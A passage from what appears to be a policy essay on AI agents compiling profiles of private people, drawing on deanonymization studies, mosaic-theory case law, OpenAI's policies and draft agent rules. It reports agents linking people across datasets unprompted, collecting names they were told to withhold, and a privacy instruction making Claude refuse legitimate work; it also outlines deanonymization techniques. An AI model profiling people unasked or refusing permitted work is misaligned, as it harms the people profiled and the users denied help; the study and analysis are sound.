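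Similar attempts earlier that year had poor results. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used GPT-4.1 to identify journalists through stylometry, the measurement of writing style. With web search alone, their agent named none correctly, and with a prepared database of authors, its first guess was right 7.8 percent of the time. News articles are a different test from conference reviews, so the gap between the results doesn't measure progress exactly.

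Rules based on collection are hard to apply when a model names an author without searching. Courts applying the mosaic theory count what the police gathered, and a developer could similarly count the pages an agent opens. But Fable 5.2 named an author without opening any pages, relying on what it had learned about people's writing in training. A person cannot remove that from an existing model by deleting her old posts.

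### Linking when nobody asks

In those experiments, the researchers asked for a profile or a name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* whether agents also identify people while doing another task. They made up pairs of small tables, such as a store's purchase records and an anonymous log of product reviews. Each table covered ten people, and exactly one person appeared in both. A user then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more.

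Without being asked, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 pointed out the person who appeared in both tables in 70 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the kind of clue. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25 to 50 percent of cases and its GPT-5 in 0 to 25 percent. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of cases. The models therefore seem to differ more in what they do unprompted than in ability.

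The study's design made linking likely because the questions required both tables, there was always one match to find, and there were no near-duplicates. An agent on the open web has to deal with many people who nearly match. The study is good evidence that agents link data without being asked, but it can't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

Ko and colleagues also tried telling the agents to protect privacy. For the ordinary business questions, Claude's average linking rate fell from 77 percent to 7 percent, while its task completion score dropped only from 0.97 to 0.92 out of 1. When the user named a target and asked for that person's record, the instruction worked equally well, but Claude's task completion score dropped from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate parts of the work.

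An agent may have found a person's name even if it leaves the name out of its answer. When Wen and Li told their agents not to identify anyone in a sample of 143 interviews, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the name had appeared in its search results. More than half of these answers still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark for what agents collect, likewise found that they often gather sensitive information their tasks don't require, and that checking only the final answer misses this.

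A similar distinction arises in the phone location cases. Under its six-hour rule, the Massachusetts court counted all the data police received. By that standard, an agent would already have gone too far when it retrieved the name, even if its user never saw it.

### People with few traces, and people wrongly named

Most of these studies chose people who were fairly easy to find, and results for others are much lower. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69 percent of Reddit comments when the user had more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, 13 percent when the user had 1 to 50, and 2 percent when the user had none. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews about people's use of AI at work, from which the publisher had removed names. They found a consistent match for only 43, or 3.4 percent, and could not confirm that all of those were right.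 They relied mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, so a stronger one might have found more.

These low figures are more reassuring for someone who posts anonymously and rarely than for the woman in the opening example, whose name the user already has. The county, her employer, the running club, her church and her sister published the facts about her, and she may never have posted anything herself. Three-quarters of the volunteers whom Chen and colleagues profiled found information that somebody had published without their consent. The study does not separate volunteers with many online traces from those with few, so nobody yet knows how complete or accurate a profile of a person like her would be.

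Lermen and colleagues show that precision, the share of an agent's names that are right, also falls when fewer of the targets can be found. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent correctly names half the people who can be found and gives a wrong name for 2 percent of all targets. If it has 10,000 targets and all of them can be found, it gives 5,000 right names and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 96 percent. If only 100 of them can be found, it gives 50 right names and the same 200 wrong ones, so four of every five names are wrong.

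An agent can avoid many wrong identifications by answering only when it is confident. In a simulation where only one account in 10,000 had a match, Lermen and colleagues' system could find about 9 percent of the matches while keeping 90 percent of its proposed matches correct. In Wen and Li's tests, the six strongest setups with web search were right about only 18 to 45 percent of the names they suggested, but about 89 to 97 percent of the names they marked as confident. Only 0.3 percent of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and given with at least 80 percent confidence.

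But confidence ratings help only if users heed them. Someone with a grudge may act on a weak guess, and the person who suffers may have no idea why. None of these studies measured what happens to people an agent wrongly names, or to people whose profiles contain a few false facts among many true ones.

### Is a full record still too costly to be common?

Lermen and colleagues conclude that the "practical obscurity" of pseudonymous users, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Reporters Committee*, no longer holds. This conclusion is well supported for people who write a great deal online, but on the evidence so far it is too broad to cover people who write little.

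The results weaken the courts' premise more for documents than for movements. An agent cannot reconstruct four weeks of driving from the web unless someone has published where the driver went, so Alito's point about the expense of following a car still holds for many people. But an agent can now collect someone's job history, family ties and hobbies for a few dollars.

Ginsburg's test depends on what others might actually do, so low cost doesn't settle it. None of these studies measured how often people ask agents to profile someone, which is the relevant figure here, as the frequency of low helicopter flights was in *Florida v. Riley*.

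The prices also exclude the cost of verifying a profile. Chen and colleagues had to check about 8,000 facts by hand for one tool, which they said was why they tested so few people. A careful employer or journalist would still have to pay for checking, but a stalker who needs only an address could check it by going there.

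## What do AI developers' rules say about compiling information on people?

American law rarely stops a private user from having an agent compile a profile of someone, so most limits come from the company that built the agent. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, specifies how its models should behave, and its usage policies restrict what customers may do with them.

### OpenAI's rule for its models

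The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires a model to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about a person, even details that are already online. Neither users nor companies that build on the model can override this root rule. It is contrary to the public exposure rule, under which police may read a home address in county property records without a warrant. The model should not supply that address.

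OpenAI's rule applies based on the kind of information, not the amount. OpenAI says that whether information is private depends partly on context, and it explains this mostly through examples. A model may give a user the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal cell number. It may also list real estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details.

In one example close to the problem of aggregation, a user asks for a list of everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The approved answer declines to share the last four and suggests another way to approach the company. A flat refusal breaks the rules, as does an answer in which the model plans to take names from LinkedIn, guess each person's email address, test which messages bounce, and look up homes on Chicago's property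 map.

That plan fairly describes how an agent builds profiles. But in its note on the approved answer, OpenAI explains only that the answer leaves out private details, and doesn't mention any harm from combining them. It is also unclear from the approved answer whether a list of names and work emails alone would have been acceptable.

Under this rule, an agent profiling the woman in the opening example should leave out her address. Her staff page and race results are not obviously private, even though the race results suggest when her house is empty. A model could treat that inference as private because context matters, but it would have to make that judgment itself.

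Two other parts of the Model Spec make refusal less likely. Under the rule on illicit behavior, a model that can't tell what a user intends should typically assume good intentions, and should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A tenant checking on a landlord therefore doesn't have to explain why. But the model may also provide information without knowing why the user wants it, as Docusearch did when it sold Amy Boyer's work address to a client.

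The other is an exception for material that users supply themselves. A model may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, because the user already has the information and reformatting it adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a directory but weaker if a user pastes in twenty pages about one woman and asks for a summary, because the summary combines facts about her, and *Maynard* treated such a combination as more revealing than its parts. The exception covers only "limited" requests, so a model has some room to refuse.

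### OpenAI's rules for its users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, do not allow customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without those people's authorization. Customers who do so may lose access.

The sentence has two possible meanings. If "private or sensitive" describes each fact before anyone combines it with others, the ban doesn't cover the woman's staff page and race results. Judge Sentelle's sum-of-zeros argument would lead to the same result. If the phrase can also describe the finished profile, the ban covers her profile, as Judge Ginsburg's reasoning would suggest. The policy gives no example or number of facts that would show which meaning applies.

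A separate list of things customers may never do includes "inferring sensitive attributes". That fits the woman's case better, because working out her religion from a church newsletter is such an inference, even though it takes only one page. But the same item prohibits evaluating people by their "social behavior" or "personal traits", which, read literally, would stop a journalist from asking whether a senator keeps promises. OpenAI presumably doesn't want that result, so the policy's effect depends heavily on how OpenAI enforces it.

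Since the November update, customers have also needed OpenAI's approval for law enforcement uses. A detective who wants an agent to read public pages about the woman may therefore need the company's approval, even though the public exposure rule lets him read them without a judge's permission.

In a document on its privacy practices, OpenAI also says it takes steps to exclude sites that "primarily aggregate personal or sensitive information" from its training data. This exclusion resembles the state limits on criminal history summaries that the Supreme Court cited in *Reporters Committee*, but it does not prevent a model from connecting facts it learned from separate pages.

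### Contextual integrity

Privacy researchers have a more detailed account of "context", called contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in a 2004 law review article about surveillance in public. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. The developed theory describes each flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms of the transfer, such as confidentiality or consent). Changing any of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

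Suppose that the woman's employer asks a research agent about her, and the agent reports what it found in the church newsletter.

| Parameter | Church newsletter | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | Her church | The agent |
| Recipient | Mainly the congregation | Her employer |
| Type of information | She helped at a supper | She helped at a supper, so she is probably religious |
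| Transmission principle | Public thanks to a volunteer | Handed over on request, without her knowledge |

This would not cross a court's threshold, because the agent has taken only one fact from one page. It still violates contextual integrity, because the recipient and the terms have changed. If the woman asked the same agent for everything public about herself, to see what strangers can find, it might return a hundred facts. Any plausible cap would block that request, even though she is entitled to know all of them.

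The cap has one practical advantage because an agent can count facts but usually can't verify who is asking. An employer could therefore obtain the report by pretending to be the woman.

The theory is also hard to apply to facts that nobody published. "Her house is probably empty on Tuesday evenings" has no original sender, audience or terms, because the agent worked it out. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that information can become sensitive through inference, which existing categories of sensitive data miss. Their example is a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries, from which someone could infer that a home is empty. A defender of the theory could treat the conclusion as a new flow from the agent to the user, and ask what norms govern telling a stranger when a house is empty. That gives a sensible answer, but one that depends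 little on the running club's norms.

Jenkins and colleagues argue more broadly that the relevant norms are hard to identify in advance, because an agent may work in many settings at once, turn one instruction into actions across several services, and help to shape the settings whose norms it is supposed to follow. The argument came out of a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. Some thought that researchers should discard the theory, and others that they should keep its central intuition and change how they apply it. The workshop produced opinions, not measurements, but the opening example supports the argument. A single request draws on a land registry, a workplace, a sports club, a church and a family's photographs. Each source has its own norms, but none has a norm for a report that combines all five.

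This makes agents difficult to test, because whoever scores a test has to know which information flows were appropriate. One solution, similar to the *PrivacyPeek* benchmark's, is to ask whether the agent needed the information for its task. That standard works for an agent booking a restaurant, but it doesn't help when the task is to find everything about a woman, because every fact about her is then necessary.

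Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that anyone entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead, because the agent only exercises a right the user already has. Justice Rehnquist made a similar point in *Knotts* when he said the beeper merely sharpened the officers' senses.

However, Pattison and colleagues mainly object to platforms blocking agents, and do not claim to weigh every consideration. They also say developers can confine an agent to tasks its user would be "able and entitled" to perform. A user is entitled to open every page about the woman, but may not be able to compile a profile as full as those agents produced in Chen and colleagues' study.

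### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute in 2026, partly over compiled data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion on the dispute, Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the second day.

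Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he wrote, can automatically assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. This is the mosaic theory's factual claim applied to purchased data. In Amodei's view, such surveillance is legal only insofar as the law has not caught up with AI, so a contract that allows every lawful use would allow the surveillance he wanted to prohibit.

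Four months later, *Chatrie* gave phone location data more protection. But the police in that case used a warrant to get the data from Google, so the Court did not have to consider an agency that buys it.

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, reports that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning to use OpenAI's technology for it. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei, because an agency could sincerely consider mass surveillance illegal and still not count buying and combining commercial records as surveillance.

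After Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September, the D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Maynard* sixteen years earlier, upheld the other 2–1. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reported in October that 17 former officials had asked the court to reconsider. These cases concern procurement and retaliation, so they do not settle whether the government may assemble the data.

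### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department two days after Anthropic's refusal. The agreement allowed "all lawful purposes" but prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, noted that the phrase "private information" did not rule out personal data bought from brokers. An agency could have argued that openly sold records are not private, however much they reveal when combined.

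OpenAI changed the contract on March 2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's conduct had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The new language bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is an improvement because the clause can apply before anyone decides whether a record is private. A record of where someone's phone was at noon is identifiable even if it is mundane and sold by a broker. The clause also leaves out the word "mass", so it could protect a single person whom an agency tracks.

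Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* notes that because the deal's restrictions use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", they may not cover information about Americans that turns up incidentally in large datasets. AI agents strengthen this objection because they sometimes identify people unprompted, as Claude 4.5 did in Ko and colleagues' experiment. An analyst who receives a name that way has arguably not tracked anybody deliberately.

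The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". A government lawyer could read this as prohibiting only what those laws already prohibit, in which case Amodei's objection would apply again. EFF, a digital rights group, has criticized agencies for using incidental and purchased data to get around privacy protections. OpenAI replies that it has safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs the safety systems itself, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and can end the contract if the Department breaks it.

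OpenAI later adopted general principles for work with security agencies and police, which it says also cover its existing work for the Department. Under these principles, OpenAI refuses to support "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of a country's own population. Including "analysis" matters because it goes beyond the Fourth Amendment's traditional focus on collection. But "unconstrained" is as vague as the standards Kerr criticized in the *Jones* concurrences. An agency that combines a million people's records under a written internal procedure could say it has constraints.

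OpenAI expects to clarify such terms case by case, building up "case law" as a common law system does. Kolt and colleagues valued real case law partly because judges give their reasons in public. OpenAI promises to share its precedents within the company and to communicate any changes to the principles, but it does not promise to publish the decisions. It also does not provide for anyone to argue on behalf of the people in the data. Antoine Jones could challenge the tracking of his Jeep because prosecutors used the results against him in open court, but someone whose records an agency combined with OpenAI's approval might never find out.

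## Which of the courts' tests can be written as rules for an agent?

OpenAI plans to clarify words like "unconstrained" case by case. Lawmakers have long had a similar option, since they can either settle what a law requires before people act or leave a judge to settle it afterward. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a law settled beforehand a rule and one settled afterward a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was unreasonable after the drive.

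Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A law is written once but interpreted each time it is applied, so rules suit questions that come up often. Suppose a rule costs $500,000 to draft and a standard $50,000, and that resolving one request costs a cent under the rule and ten cents under the standard. The rule becomes cheaper overall after five million requests, which a popular AI product could reach quickly. Kaplow also separates this choice from how detailed a law should be. Slobogin's tiers of 20 minutes and 48 hours are a fairly complicated rule, and "searches must be reasonable" is a very simple standard.

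If an agent's specification says only "respect privacy", the model can't wait for a judge to interpret it. It has to decide what that means before it acts, and usually nobody reviews the decision. In *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch compared the *Katz* test to the obscenity law of the 1960s, when judges knew obscenity when they saw it. Justice Alito listed nine qualities of a technology that the U.S. Supreme Court has considered in such cases, including its cost, its precision and how conspicuous it is. An agent may have only seconds to weigh qualities that judges can spend months considering.

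A usable specification therefore has to rely on things the agent can observe, such as the wording of a request or the type of page, rather than a user's hidden motives. It also has to give an answer before the agent acts. Justice Kagan made this point about phone users and police officers, who need to know what the law protects "in advance (which is when the knowledge is useful)". Finally, it has to give the same answer to two users who make the same request.

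To compare the courts' tests, suppose again that a user gives an agent the woman's name and town and asks for everything public about her. This time the agent finds a school's fundraiser page instead of her sister's holiday photographs.

| Page | What it states | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's staff page | Her employer, job title and work email | 3 |
| Running club results | She ran in 11 of the last 12 Tuesday evening races | 1, or 11 if each race counts |
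| County property record | Her address, and the date and price of purchase | 3 |
| Congregation newsletter | She helped at a supper | 1 |
| School fundraiser page | Her young daughter's name and school | 2 |

### A cap on quantity

The simplest version of the mosaic theory limits how much an investigator may collect. A draft clause might read:

> Collect no more than 15 facts about any one person for the same user in any 30 days.

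The agent needs only a running count, but the count depends on what it treats as one fact. If all the race results count as one fact, the five pages contain 10 facts and the cap has no effect, but if each race counts separately, they contain 20. In that case, an agent that opens the pages in the order of the table has 14 facts after the race results, and its fifteenth is her address. If it leaves the property record until last, it reaches the cap before opening that record. Whether the user learns where she lives may therefore depend on how a search engine happened to rank the pages.

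A cap on duration is no easier to apply. When police follow a car, the time they spend watching is also the period they learn about. But an agent can spend five minutes reading about twelve weeks of races and a house purchase from years ago, so a developer would have to choose whether to limit the time the agent spends reading or the period it reads about.

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr imagines police tracking two suspects for a week. They learn little about the one who hardly drives and a great deal about the one who drives for hours every day. A cap on the number of facts has the same defect as a limit on days, because it treats 15 facts about someone's career like 15 facts about her illness. Weighting each fact by its bits of identifying information would not help, since bits measure how rare a fact is, not how private.

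Pattison and colleagues propose a three-part check for online platforms that want to block agents. A restriction should advance its aim, go no further than necessary, and do more good than harm. Developers can also apply the check to their own limits. A cap on the number of facts an agent collects about a person does badly on the first part. A woman died after Docusearch sold a single work address, while a researcher could collect 200 facts about a senator's votes without harming anyone. A cap would work better as a trigger for reviewing possible bulk profiling than as a limit.

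### Protected categories

After *Chatrie*, police need a warrant for phone location data in any amount. A developer could protect several kinds of information in the same way, as OpenAI's Model Spec already does to some extent:

> Never report a person's home address, movements, health, religion, sexual life, finances or children, even if a public page states them.

The agent can apply the clause as soon as it knows what kind of fact it has found, without having to remember what it collected earlier. The clause clearly excludes the woman's address and her daughter's school, and clearly allows her job title.

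The other pages are harder to classify. In *Chatrie*, Alito gave location data from Apple Pay, a payment service, as one hard case. He added that a single company may now provide phone plans, location services, payments and shopping, and combine a customer's data from all of them, which makes the kinds of records harder to separate. The woman's race results are similarly hard to classify because they are sports results that also show where she was on 11 evenings. The newsletter reports volunteering, but it also suggests a religion. Two careful engineers could label these pages differently, and the same model could label them differently on two occasions.

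A developer can reduce the inconsistency by deciding the difficult cases beforehand, which is the extra drafting work that Kaplow associates with rules. But each decision creates its own errors. If race results count as movements, the agent can't tell a runner how a clubmate did last week, and if they don't, it can report every Tuesday on which the woman was out. The clause also doesn't limit facts outside its list, so a user could get a complete history of her career and hobbies.

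### What the whole reveals

In *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), Judge Ginsburg of the D.C. Circuit explained how a month of trips can reveal more than each trip does on its own. Quoting the psychologist Kurt Koffka, he called the whole "something different than the sum of its parts" rather than something greater.

The fundraiser page illustrates the difference. From the race results and the property record, an agent would infer that the woman's house is probably empty on Tuesday evenings. Once it learns that she has a young daughter, it has to replace that conclusion with one that could be more dangerous, which is that the girl may be at home with a babysitter.

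A clause based on this reasoning might read:

> Before answering, list the conclusions a reader could draw from the whole report that no single source states. If a conclusion shows when or where someone could find a person or her family in private, remove facts until the reader can no longer draw it.

The phrase about a single page follows the definition of aggregated information by Chen and colleagues. In their example, someone posts a masked screenshot of an email accepting a paper for a security conference and calls it a first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The conference publishes its accepted papers with author order and affiliations. An agent can infer that the person is the first author of one of these papers and then look for authors in that city. Masking the screenshot did not prevent this because the risk came from details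 that seemed safe to leave in.

An agent can apply this definition because it can check whether any one page supports a conclusion. The agent would leave out the woman's address so that a reader couldn't connect her Tuesday absences or her daughter to the house. It would also have to leave out the date and price of the purchase, because anyone could use them to find the entry in the county's records. It would keep the newsletter, because a reader can guess her religion from that page alone.

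However, the agent has to assemble the profile before it can judge what the profile reveals, and Kagan refused in *Chatrie* to judge a search by its results. The clause can therefore limit what the agent reports but not what it collects, and the company's logs may still contain everything.

The result also depends on the reader. A neighbor who knows where the woman lives needs only the race results to learn when she is out. Two models, or one model run twice, may also list different conclusions.

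### What an ordinary person could find

Ginsburg's test for exposure, which asks what a stranger "might actually do", suggests comparing the agent with a person who doesn't have one:

> Report only what someone with a search engine, but no AI agent, would probably find in two hours.

An agent can roughly estimate how long a search would take by hand. Finding the woman's five pages probably takes only a few searches for her name, so the clause would allow the whole profile. But the clause depends on whether a stranger could compile the profile, while Ginsburg was concerned with how likely that was. Hardly any stranger would look up the woman's races, congregation and daughter's school, so a clause closer to *Maynard* would block most of the profile. That version would be hard for an agent to apply because it has no figures on how often people look each other up.

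A test based on what is ordinary also changes as habits do. In *Chatrie*, the government's lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of active Google account holders had turned on Location History. Kagan asked whether users would lose protection if a popular feature went out of fashion or was common only in one age group. If most people come to use research agents, using one will be ordinary, and a clause based on ordinary means will no longer limit anything.

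The draft clause avoids this by excluding AI agents from the comparison. Courts have sometimes used a baseline from the past too. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that it tries to preserve the "degree of privacy against government" that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. But a fixed baseline would prevent much of the work that makes agents useful, such as reading a mayor's expense claims for a whole term. It would also allow whatever is easy to find, however harmful. For example, anyone who knows the woman's name can get her address from the county in a few minutes.

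### Complete databases

A developer could turn Kagan's concern about access to a complete record into a limit on sources:

> Do not query any database that records the past movements or activities of most people in an area, however little the user asks for.

Before anyone makes a request, the developer would investigate each source and list the forbidden ones, which might include license plate archives, location data from brokers and face search engines. The agent then only has to check whether the source it is about to query is on the list. Of the six tests, this one comes closest to a pure rule in Kaplow's sense, because it takes a lot of work to write but little to apply, and it gives consistent results.

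The staff page, race results, newsletter and fundraiser page would all pass, because each covers a small group. The county's property records cover every homeowner for decades, so a literal reading of the clause excludes them, although one entry reveals little about how the owner lives. Deleting the words "or activities" would allow the agent to use the property record, including her address. A strict reading would also ban search engines, the agent's main tool, because they cover most people who appear on the web and can find pages from years ago.

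The case law is less settled than *Chatrie* may suggest on whether potential invasions of privacy matter. When the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether long surveillance by eye could be a search, it quoted earlier holdings that only actual, not potential, invasions of privacy are searches. In *Chatrie*, by contrast, what police did look up counted as a search partly because of what they could have looked up. Developers have a practical reason to prefer the *Chatrie* approach, because they can check what a database contains more easily than they can predict what every user will do with it.

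The clause does not cover profiles built from scattered pages or posts, as when Chen and colleagues' agent worked out a volunteer's weekly travel.

### Staged collection

In *Chatrie*, Justice Jackson called the officers' freedom to choose whose movements and names to get a "roving commission", borrowing a phrase from a 1967 wiretapping case. A specification that tells an agent to "try to minimize personal information" has much the same defect. A stricter clause might read:

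> Before opening any page, the agent must write down what the user needs to find out and which kinds of facts would answer it. The agent may open only pages likely to contain those facts. Someone other than the user and the agent must approve any step that identifies an unnamed person or reveals where a named person lives.

The approval step covers two situations because police in a geofence case start with a place and look for a name, whereas the user researching the woman starts with her name and could find her home.

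The request about her fails under the first sentence, because the user asks for "everything public about her" without saying what he needs to find out. The agent can see this from the request alone. If the user explains that he is meeting her next week about a sales contract, the agent can open the staff page and stop there.

A vague criterion, such as "to find out whether she is trustworthy", could justify opening almost any page. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a search should be "carefully tailored to its justifications". A reviewer could hold written criteria to that standard, but human reviewers are slow and expensive. A second AI model would be cheaper, though it might share the agent's mistakes if the same company trained both in similar ways.

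### Six answers to one request

The table compares what the draft clauses would let the agent report about the woman.

| Test | Staff page | Race results | Property record | Newsletter | Fundraiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 15 facts, counting each race | Yes | Yes | Address only | No | No |
| Protected categories | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably not | No |
| What the whole reveals | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
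| What an ordinary person could find | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete databases | Yes | Yes | No, if read literally | Yes | Yes |
| Staged collection, no purpose given | No | No | No | No | No |

The cap gives the worst result, because an agent following it would report where she lives but withhold that she helped at a supper. The whole-profile and complete-database clauses agree here, but for unrelated reasons. If she had published her address on a blog, the database clause would let the agent report it, but the whole-profile clause would not. If the agent had found only the staff page and the property record, the whole-profile clause would allow the address, but the database clause, read literally, would still exclude it.

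### Who is asking, and about whom?

Only staged collection considers why the user wants the information. The other tests leave this out because courts consider it later, when they decide whether a search was reasonable. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* explains that the circumstances matter a great deal at that stage, and that officers may search some people on probation without any suspicion. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie* opinion adds that police may still be able to run a geofence search without a warrant in an emergency.

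Alito's exception for extraordinary offenses in *Jones* is a rare case where the purpose of an investigation affects whether a search happened. A developer who copies only the tests for whether a search happened therefore leaves out most of the law on good reasons for searching.

Four other requests show how much this matters. A reporter asks whether a county commissioner has used public money for private trips. A firm wants to vet a roofing contractor before hiring him. A mother is looking for her adult son, who stopped answering his phone two weeks ago. A man wants to know where his former partner works, and the answer is on her employer's website.

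| Request | Cap | Protected categories | The whole | Ordinary person | Complete databases | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner's spending | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for her public role |
| Contractor's record | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for his work |
| Missing son's location | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Depends on source | Help without revealing it |
| Former partner's workplace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

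The commissioner's expense claims contain hundreds of facts about her finances and travel, and it would take a person days to compare them with her official calendar. The tests that block a reporter's request for this comparison treat her like any private individual. Her public role is a good reason to allow it, because she was spending the county's money. The same reason would apply if a taxpayer asked, but it would not justify looking up her daughter's school.

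In the contractor's case, purpose mainly determines what to leave out. The firm needs to know about his license, his insurance and any lawsuits over earlier roofs. Most of the tests would also let the agent mention that he helped at a church supper, which has nothing to do with roofing and could tempt the firm to discriminate. Contextual integrity handles this better, because it takes account of who receives the information.

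The mother has a sympathetic reason to ask where her son is, but a person's location is among the most sensitive facts about them. If he is in danger, her request resembles the emergencies that excuse police from getting a warrant. But he may have cut off contact, perhaps to get away from someone in the family, and an agent can't tell which is true. The agent could help her contact hospitals and the police, and write a message for someone to pass on if they find him. The son would then decide whether she learns where he is, so the approval step in staged collection would belong to the person it affects most.

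The former partner's request is the most dangerous of the four, and five tests allow it because it involves only one fact from one page. Staged collection might allow it too, because his question is specific and doesn't concern her home. The D.C. Circuit said a month of tracking gives a picture of someone's life that he expects nobody to have, "short perhaps of his spouse". A former partner may already have most of that picture, including her routine, her friends and her car, and need only the one fact that has changed since she left. An agent that counts the facts it collects can't include the ones he already knows.

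He could also have a legitimate reason, such as serving court papers about their child. But a lawyer or a process server can do that without telling him where she works.

Purpose is important but hard to verify because people can lie about it. One solution is for the agent to use the stated purpose to limit what it looks for, and never use it to justify revealing sensitive facts. Someone who falsely claims to be vetting a contractor would then get only the contractor's license and lawsuit records. The subject's role is easier to check because governments publish the names of their officials. It is less clear how to treat the owner of a private company that depends on public contracts.

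### An illustrative specification

The following draft is an untested illustration that combines parts of the six tests with limits based on purpose and public role.

1. If a request concerns an identifiable living person, write down what the user needs to find out and which kinds of facts would answer it. If the user asks for everything, ask what he or she wants to know.
2. Open only pages likely to contain those facts. Leave other facts about the person out of your notes and your answer.
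3. Do not reveal a person's home, present location, routine, health, religion or sexual life, or anything about his or her children, even if a public page states it.
4. If the person holds or seeks public office, you may report any amount about what he or she did in that role, including official travel. Rule 3 still protects the rest of his or her life.
5. Do not query databases of people's past movements or faces.
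6. Before answering, remove any combination of facts from which a reader could work out something that rule 3 protects.
7. Treat a workplace like a home if the conversation suggests that the user is a former partner or means harm.
8. A trained reviewer, who is neither the user nor the agent, may approve an exception to rule 3 after reading the purpose. If someone may be in danger, help the user contact the police or pass on a message in the meantime.

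Rules 3 and 5 are mostly rules in Kaplow's sense, while Rules 6 and 7 are standards that the model has to interpret. Rule 1 is a mixture, because what it permits varies by request but is settled before the search begins, as with a warrant. Under Rule 1, the agent asks about the user's intent in order to choose which pages to open. This differs from asking in order to decide whether to refuse, which OpenAI says a model should never do, although a user who gets no answer until he explains himself may not notice the difference.

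The draft would still allow some dangerous requests. The former partner could pose as a customer, and the agent would give him the staff page. He could also split his request into harmless questions, which makes rule 6 hard to apply. It also fails when a reader already knows the missing piece. A user who wants the woman's address can get it from the county's website without an agent.

It would also block some good requests. Suppose a reporter suspects that a council member doesn't live in the district she represents. The story depends on her home and her routine, both of which rule 3 protects, so the reporter would have to wait for a reviewer. A woman who asks what strangers can find out about her would not see her own address in the answer, because the agent can't confirm who she is.

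The reviewers would be a weak point as well. If a service handled a million requests a day and one in a thousand needed a ten-minute review, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. About six people would be enough if each review took three minutes, the median for warrant reviews in the study TeachPrivacy cited, but reviews that quick might catch little.

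## Can a limit on accumulation be enforced across queries, sessions and agents?

Rule 6 of the illustrative specification requires an agent to remove any combination of facts from which a reader could work out something protected, such as a home address. The agent applies the rule to one answer at a time. Suppose the user asks on Monday which month the woman bought her house, and on Thursday, in a new conversation, what she paid for it. Suppose also that 40 houses in her county were sold that month and 25 have sold at that price over the years, but only one sale matches both. Neither answer breaks the rule on its own, but together they identify her entry in the county's records, which gives her address.

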